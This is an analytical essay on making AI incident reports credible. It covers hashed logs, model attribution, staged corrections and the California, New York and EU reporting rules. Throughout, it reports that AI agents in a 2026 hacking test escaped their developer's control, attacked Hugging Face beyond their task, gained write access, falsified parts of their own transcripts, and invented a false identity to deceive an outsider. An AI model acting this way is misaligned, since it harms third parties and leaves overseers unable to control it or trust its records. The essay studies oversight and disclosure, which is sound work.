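A proof of inclusion shows that an entry has not changed since the company published the root, but not that the entry was true to begin with. Investigators in 2026 found that agents had falsified some of their own records, and a tamper-evident log would have preserved the false versions. Developers can reduce the risk of false entries by recording an agent's commands and network traffic with separate software that the agent cannot reach.

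The proof also cannot show that the company logged everything. If entries have consecutive numbers, an outsider can notice that number 4,017 is missing, but not that something was never logged at all. For example, staff who want to avoid leaving a record can talk by phone.

Outsiders can test a company's log for missing entries if they have records of their own. Suppose Hugging Face picked 50 of the agents' actions from its logs and asked OpenAI to prove that each one was in a log it had committed to before the companies spoke. If OpenAI's log had missed a random 5% of actions, it would contain all 50 only about 8% of the time. Finding all 50 would therefore be good evidence that the log included nearly all the actions that reached Hugging Face. It would be poor evidence about actions that never left OpenAI's network, and no evidence about what its managers said to one another.

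### Proving which model was running

A company could also keep every transcript intact but attribute some of them to the wrong model. OpenAI said in its August technical report that two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a "highly capable, internal-only research model", which it said was responsible for most of the attack. According to Dubach, the company said it had never intended to release the internal model and had since deactivated it. OpenAI may well be right about which model did more, but it also has a commercial interest in attributing most of the attack to the model it doesn't sell.

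Researchers have been developing ways to check such claims. In one approach, the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can later prove cryptographically that a model with exactly those weights produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so a developer is unlikely to do it for every step of every agent.

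A cheaper approach is for a trusted outsider to rerun a sample of steps from the transcripts with the same model, inputs and settings. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change a few words, so the outsider checks whether the recorded text is a likely output of that model rather than requiring an exact match. A small sample can be enough to include a widespread error. If OpenAI had put the wrong model's name on 300 of the 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood received, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

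Either method could also expose an edited transcript if the model would have been very unlikely to write the edited passage. But both methods help little with the questions that worried OpenAI's critics most. Proof that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a particular line does not show who let the model run, whether anyone read the line at the time, or whether the company handed over every transcript. Both methods also require the developer to keep the model's weights. If OpenAI had deleted its internal model when it said the model was "deactivated", nobody could use either method to check the company's statements about it.

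### Reports that arrive in stages

Most people will never check a hash and will learn about an incident from what the organisation publishes. Early reports are bound to contain gaps and mistakes, so readers need to be able to see how the account changes.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a series of linked reports, some of which already have legal deadlines. The body that receives the first report gives it a number, and the follow-up and final reports carry the same number and an automatic date. For each important date and quantity, the organisation must mark its answer as known, estimated or unknown. The first report describes what the system did and leaves detailed explanations of the cause for later.

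The Pentagon's first figure for Khamisiyah needed labels like these. An organisation can still mark a guess as known, but the labels make the overstatement easier to identify afterwards. They also give a cautious official a simple way to avoid overstating what is known.

Hugging Face's reports on the July attack came fairly close to this model, although no authority had required them. In its first notice, the company stated plainly what it did not know. On 27 July it published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which linked back to the notice, and it later corrected the report.

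| Question | First notice, 16 July | Account by mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Which model carried out the attack? | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model |
| Did it reach customers' content? | Still under assessment | Yes, five datasets |
| How long did it last? | "Over a weekend" | About four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face |
| Did it alter published software? | No | No, but the agents had gained permission to alter some source code |

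The last row shows why the wording of a reassurance matters. As far as anyone has found, the published software was clean, as the first notice said. But a reader would probably not have guessed from the notice that the agents had obtained write access. Dubach recommends separate sentences about what an intruder could read, what it could change and what reached the public.

The later report linked to the first notice, but the notice did not link to the report. On 25 November, the notice still said that the company did not know which model was behind the attack, although the report had named it. Someone who found the notice through a search engine could have left with an answer that was four months out of date.

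### A correction in public view

Hugging Face made at least two significant corrections to its July report. One clarified that the agents' whole campaign, including time on other companies' systems, lasted about four and a half days, and that they spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face.

These figures are easy to confuse. The agent's more than 17,600 actions were spread over the whole campaign, and the two and a half days or so it spent inside Hugging Face were part of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported on 29 July that the agent had spent those days in the company's system before it began hacking, and that all the actions came after that. In the newspaper's version, the company had failed to notice a dormant intruder, which would have been a different and more embarrassing failure.

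The other correction, on 30 July, mainly affected outsiders. OpenAI made clear that the people who maintain ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems it was using, had played no part in running the test, so they were under suspicion for only three days. It also stopped stating as fact that the stolen datasets held the answers to the test, and wrote instead that they appeared to be connected with it.

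Dubach could describe these changes because Hugging Face keeps the text of its blog on GitHub, which stores every version of a file. Anyone can compare the old and new wording and see the date of the change. GitHub also uses the chaining method described above, since each edit's identifier is a hash that covers the new text and the previous edit. Dubach's article includes two of these identifiers in its links. If Hugging Face rewrote the page's history, the new identifiers would not match the ones in the article.

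But few readers will look through an edit history. A dated note at the top of the report, giving the old claim beside the new one, would reach many more people. It would also help journalists who had repeated the old claim correct their stories.

### A correction that took six months

In 2023, Microsoft left a mistaken explanation in place for much longer. That May and June, attackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge credentials and break into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. On 6 September, Microsoft reported that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory that included the key, that staff had moved the copy to a less protected network, and that the attackers had probably stolen the key from there.

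The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the breach, found that Microsoft had never located a saved copy containing the key. Microsoft acknowledged to the board in November that its public explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it. By then the board was finishing its review and had repeatedly asked whether the company planned a correction.

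Microsoft had called this only the most probable way the attackers had obtained the key, and had admitted that it no longer had logs that could show the theft. In Sidhu and colleagues' terms, the theft from the less protected network was an estimate. But Microsoft presented the crash and the saved copy of the key as findings, and said it had fixed the faults that had let the key leak. Once Microsoft knew that it had no such copy, customers had less reason to believe that it had fixed the right problem. Customers were still relying on its assurance that the faults were fixed when Microsoft privately told the board that the explanation was wrong.

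The State Department discovered the intrusion because it was paying Microsoft for more detailed logs than most customers received. Many of the other victims had no comparable logs and depended on Microsoft to tell them that someone had read their mail.

The comparison makes Hugging Face look somewhat better than it should. Its corrections did it little harm, and the one on 30 July mostly spared other people from blame, whereas Microsoft would have had to admit that it did not know how attackers had obtained one of its most sensitive keys. Outsiders could better judge how promptly a company corrects a damaging error if each correction gave both the date the company learned of the mistake and the date it changed the text. In Microsoft's case, those dates would have been more than three months apart.

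## Legal duties to report, and what the public gets to see

The board that kept asking Microsoft about a correction had no power to order one. Where a law requires a company to report a failure, silence implies that nothing reportable happened, and officials can punish the company if that is false. A deadline also limits how long the company can wait to see whether anyone else has noticed.

How much a legal duty to report adds to credibility depends partly on the penalty. Suppose hiding an incident would save a company $10 million in lost business. A fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, would not deter the company even if discovery were certain. The EU can fine a company 3% of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. That fine would make hiding the incident unprofitable if the chance of discovery were above about 0.7%.

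Most of these reports go to officials, and the public never reads them. A confidential report can still make a company's public statements more believable, because an official who has read it could recognise a false statement. This works only if the report is detailed enough to show that a statement is false and the official is free to act on it.

### What an omission cost Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

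Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within a day and again after ten days. Both reports left out the dragging. Staff met California officials the day after the crash and tried to show them a video, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A law firm later hired by Cruise blamed poor internet connections for some of the failed attempts to show the video. It also found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time of the meetings.

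On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. California's utilities commission later fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal safety agency fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution. A month later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

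The fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage, and officials could impose it within 22 days because the cars needed a permit. Developers need no permit to train or test an AI model in California or New York, so officials there have none to suspend. The European Commission has a comparable power, since it can restrict a model's sale in the EU.

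The law firm attributed Cruise's conduct to poor leadership and bad judgment, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Ten months later, Cruise made its admission to prosecutors. Outsiders might never have learned of the omission if the car had not recorded the crash.

### What the laws require

Three sets of rules cover, or will soon cover, the largest AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required reports from the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers a detailed way to comply.

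| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same definition | Death or serious harm to health, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure |
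| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
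| What the public gets | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly report from the new office | No required publication of incident reports |

California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's runs from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer in New York could therefore take a month to make that determination and still meet the 72-hour deadline. The new office can write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it could limit how long a developer may deliberate.

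The American reports can also be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use of a model. New York asks for the same four things, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A California developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The EU code calls for much more, including a root cause analysis, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

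SB 53 requires every developer above its computing threshold to report, but its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer with less revenue could therefore break the reporting rule without risking a fine under the act.

Other parts of SB 53 affect more directly whether the public can believe a developer. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that redacts a safety document it is legally required to publish must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points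 out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must reveal.

### Why California's definition missed most of the 2026 incidents

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. A spokesperson said SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

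Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how such an attack could fall outside the law. Three of the four kinds of incident the law covers require physical injury, death or mass damage, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

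When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The METR and Redwood investigators later found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. They published this finding 16 days after the state official gave his view. The deception probably also fell outside what the test was designed to provoke, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill.

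Arnold and Llerena thought the risk of catastrophe would be the hardest requirement to meet. California's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developers' control, and the agents did both. But the law also requires a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cautious official could argue that agents willing to attack one company unprompted might attack a hospital next, while a developer's lawyer could reply that the agents stole some datasets and hurt nobody. Both readings are reasonable, and the developer is the first to decide which to follow.

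The other incidents fit even less well.

| Incident | California's definition | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Disputed; the state said no | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Posts on the German wiki | Doubtful, as nobody was hurt | No clear category |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Probably not, as the models were not clearly deceiving Anthropic | Possibly serious cybersecurity breaches |
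| UK institute's tests | Probably not, as the agents deceived a stranger rather than their developer | Unclear, as the attempt failed |

California's definition counts only deception of the developer. Oddly, this excludes an agent that invents a false identity to fool an outsider, as the last row shows.

OpenAI made its announcement about Hugging Face a day after identifying its own agents, so better deadlines would have made little difference there. They could have led to earlier disclosure of the wiki episode, if the definition had covered it. A 15-day deadline, counted from the first visit by an address linked to OpenAI, would have fallen on 6 July, two months before the company acknowledged the episode.

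The EU code might have prompted a much earlier report. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If agents taking control of OpenAI's own server counted as one, and the five days began on 5 July, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A regulator could hardly have stopped the attack with one day's notice, but having to write the report might have made OpenAI's managers think harder about restarting the tests.

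Legislators had considered wider definitions. In California, they narrowed some categories to events that actually cause harm, according to an Assembly committee analysis. New York's original bill would have covered models acting without a user's request or escaping control, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. New York then adopted California's definition. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right.

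Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in dangerous fields or expose a security failure. Officials would receive many more reports, some of them trivial, but that seems reasonable when the first report can be a few sentences long. The proposal also avoids asking a developer to prove deception before anyone has investigated. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself wants SB 53 "amended to expand safeguards".

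### Inquiries after the fact

Officials asked questions despite the narrow reporting rules. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief said the first requests to leading developers included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

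The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers doubt that it has jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. That exemption is easier to claim for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Stanciuc also reports the counterargument that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

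California used powers that do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a legal demand for information at the end of September. The state sued in November. It alleged that weak safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). It also alleged that OpenAI had made deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A trial could make internal messages public, which a confidential report would not do. But companies often settle before trial, and courts can seal commercial secrets.

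The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license outside organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is fair for Anthropic's incidents, but Hugging Face had already traced its attacker to a server name that belonged to OpenAI. The bill was still a proposal in August, and Mission Local noted in September that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. Licensed inspectors could catch weak safeguards before an accident, but they would help less with an incident the developer had not told them about, unless they could also search its records.

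### Does publicity discourage reporting?

Some safety specialists worry that publishing every report would make reports fewer and vaguer. The best evidence for this comes from aviation. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

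The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

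In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported, and kept the reports from journalists. Its air traffic service said it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Incidents themselves had not increased that much, so most must have gone unreported before. But Denmark introduced the duty, immunity and confidentiality together, so the figures don't show how much confidentiality contributed.

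Both schemes protect individuals, and the argument is weaker for companies. There are many thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who made the mistake. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, so a report that agents had attacked a large model-hosting site would identify OpenAI even without its name. If California instead publishes only that five developers had a total of three incidents, readers will not know which developer to doubt. The first summary may also omit the best-known AI accident of 2026, because the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report it.

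Aviation also never relied on confidential reports alone. NASA's scheme gives no immunity for accidents or crimes, and the NTSB publishes its findings on accidents. AI regulators could likewise keep confidential reporting separate from public disclosure. An engineer could describe a near miss in confidence, and the regulator could publish an anonymous account of the lesson. If an agent reached somebody else's system, the developer would have to publish a short notice giving its own name, the date and the known effects. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar division for internal use of models, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators.

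A developer might then describe accidents as near misses to keep them private. The rule for publication should therefore depend on something outsiders can check, such as whether the agent accessed a computer that the developer did not own. The German wiki incident would have met that test, regardless of what OpenAI thought of its research value.

California's legislators justified keeping reports confidential by saying that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Neither danger explains why the public should never learn that a particular developer filed a report. Arnold and Llerena also note that after OpenAI's announcement, outsiders such as academics, rival companies' employees and sceptics raised many of the questions that still needed answers.

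### Military systems and classified incidents

The reporting laws do not cover most military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If such a contract prohibited a developer from telling California about a failure in a targeting system, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53.

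The public therefore depends on people who can see classified records. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine them, but the defence secretary may block an investigation on national security grounds and must then explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. Congressional committees can receive classified briefings, and the Pentagon must send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, but members who read a classified annex usually cannot tell voters what it contains.

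Courts sometimes accept a government's claim of secrecy without checking it. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that disclosure would endanger military secrets, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. Half a century later, a daughter of one of the dead found the declassified report. It described missing heat shields that might have prevented an engine fire, and revealed little about the secret equipment. A judge could have read it in private and given the widows the part about the engine.

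A public version of a report on a classified AI incident could similarly give the date, the general location and the number of people harmed. It could also state whether AI had recommended the action, whether a person had approved it, whether the main fault lay in the data, the software or the human checks, and whether the system was still in use. The armed force could withhold sensor performance, intelligence sources and the software's exact weaknesses. An inspector general who had read the full report could state in the public version whether the omissions changed the report's conclusions.

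After the Minab strike, for example, the Pentagon could have disclosed whether Maven had recommended the school as a target without explaining how Maven works. Even that disclosure could help an enemy hide weapons in places the system was likely to misclassify. That risk could justify delaying disclosure while engineers repaired the fault.

### Staff who contradict the official account

An employee may be the only person able to reveal that a report omits something. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also let employees report these concerns anonymously within the company, and must give those who do monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed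 to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late changes to the bill excluded most people who work for AI companies. The final text protects reports of any violation of the act, although the article describes protected disclosures as limited to four types of incident. California's older whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations to the authorities. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

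EU law protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. In some cases it also protects those who go to the press, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. American service members may take complaints to Congress or an inspector general, but they have no comparable right to give classified evidence to a reporter. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst who leaked documents about drone strikes, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021.

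SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, so it did not cover the OpenAI employees who told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. An employee whose job qualified could have gone to the attorney general, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The episode was probably not a reportable incident, so keeping it quiet may not have violated the act.
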